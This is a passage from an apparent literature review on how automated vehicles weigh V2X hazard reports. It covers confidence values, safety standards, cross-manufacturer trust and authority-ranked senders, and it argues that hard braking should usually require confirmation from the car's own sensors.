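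Other researchers treat a report as one more imperfect sensor and use probability to combine it with other sensor data. Antonopoulos and colleagues do this with their occupancy grid, which also shows which areas are uncertain. They note that one uncertain cell close to a car can matter more than many far away. *UNCAP* (2025) presents a planner that receives short written descriptions of nearby vehicles, each with a confidence value, from other cars. In one example, a car reports a fast vehicle about six metres from the receiver with a confidence of 0.76, and gives its own position a confidence of 1.00.

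This works well for honest errors if designers know how often they occur. But a sender's confidence value reflects its doubts about its own sensors, and a dishonest sender can set the value to 1.00. Antonopoulos and colleagues also assume that the observations are independent, but copied reports are not independent.

In *ADAS & V2X*, Autotalks, which makes V2X chips, expects V2X to become a sensor that can brake the car. It acknowledges that cameras and radar can check each other before automatic braking, while V2X detects dangers that no other sensor can, so V2X needs a different way to avoid false braking. Autotalks has a commercial interest in V2X, but the problem it describes is real.

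Safety standards address parts of this problem. ISO 26262 covers dangers from faulty electronics, and ISO 21448 covers dangers from the limits of systems that work as designed. A deliberately false report sent by a working radio in another car is also a security problem, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. In *S2V2X*, Pimentel (2023) used the first two standards, among others, to derive requirements for V2X in automatic emergency braking. The DLR team's *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* notes that this framework doesn't specify how a car should handle unreliable data while driving.

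A carmaker that lets V2X messages trigger braking also depends on equipment that its competitors built and maintain. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions, Phase 2* (2025) therefore examines "mutual trust" between manufacturers, including its technical, organisational and certification aspects. Certification could show that another company's cars report accurately when they work properly, but it couldn't rule out dishonest owners.

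A third approach ranks senders by authority. RTEAM, for example, gives government vehicles a higher score, and *Evaluating Granularity in Markov Chain-Based Trust Models for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) lists a driver's role among the factors in trust, along with past behaviour and experience. This approach assumes that officials have better information and more to lose by lying. *ROBOPOL* (2025) extends the idea to a robot that directs traffic, sending cars hazard notices and priority instructions by V2X while signalling to people in a form they can understand. The project describes balancing authority and trust as a key challenge.

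Officials can still be wrong, as when Waze's own closures account marked open highways in Alaska as closed. Giving their messages more weight also makes their credentials more valuable to a thief. RTEAM's simulations didn't test false official messages, because only ordinary vehicles sent false reports. CREST's tests gave all vehicles the same rank, so they don't show how much rank helps.

These positions conflict mainly over hard braking. A car's sensors can't detect a crash three kilometres away, so the car has to rely on reports when rerouting, and both probabilities and rank help it judge them. It should normally brake hard only if its sensors detect the hazard, because braking for a false alarm can injure people and the car can often slow down and check first. The exception is a hazard that the sensors won't detect until it is too late to stop, even after the car has slowed.

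A police officer's report is evidence of a crash, but an officer's order can require a car to stop even if the road looks clear. In the cost rule, an order raises *M* because ignoring a genuine one can break the law and endanger emergency crews.
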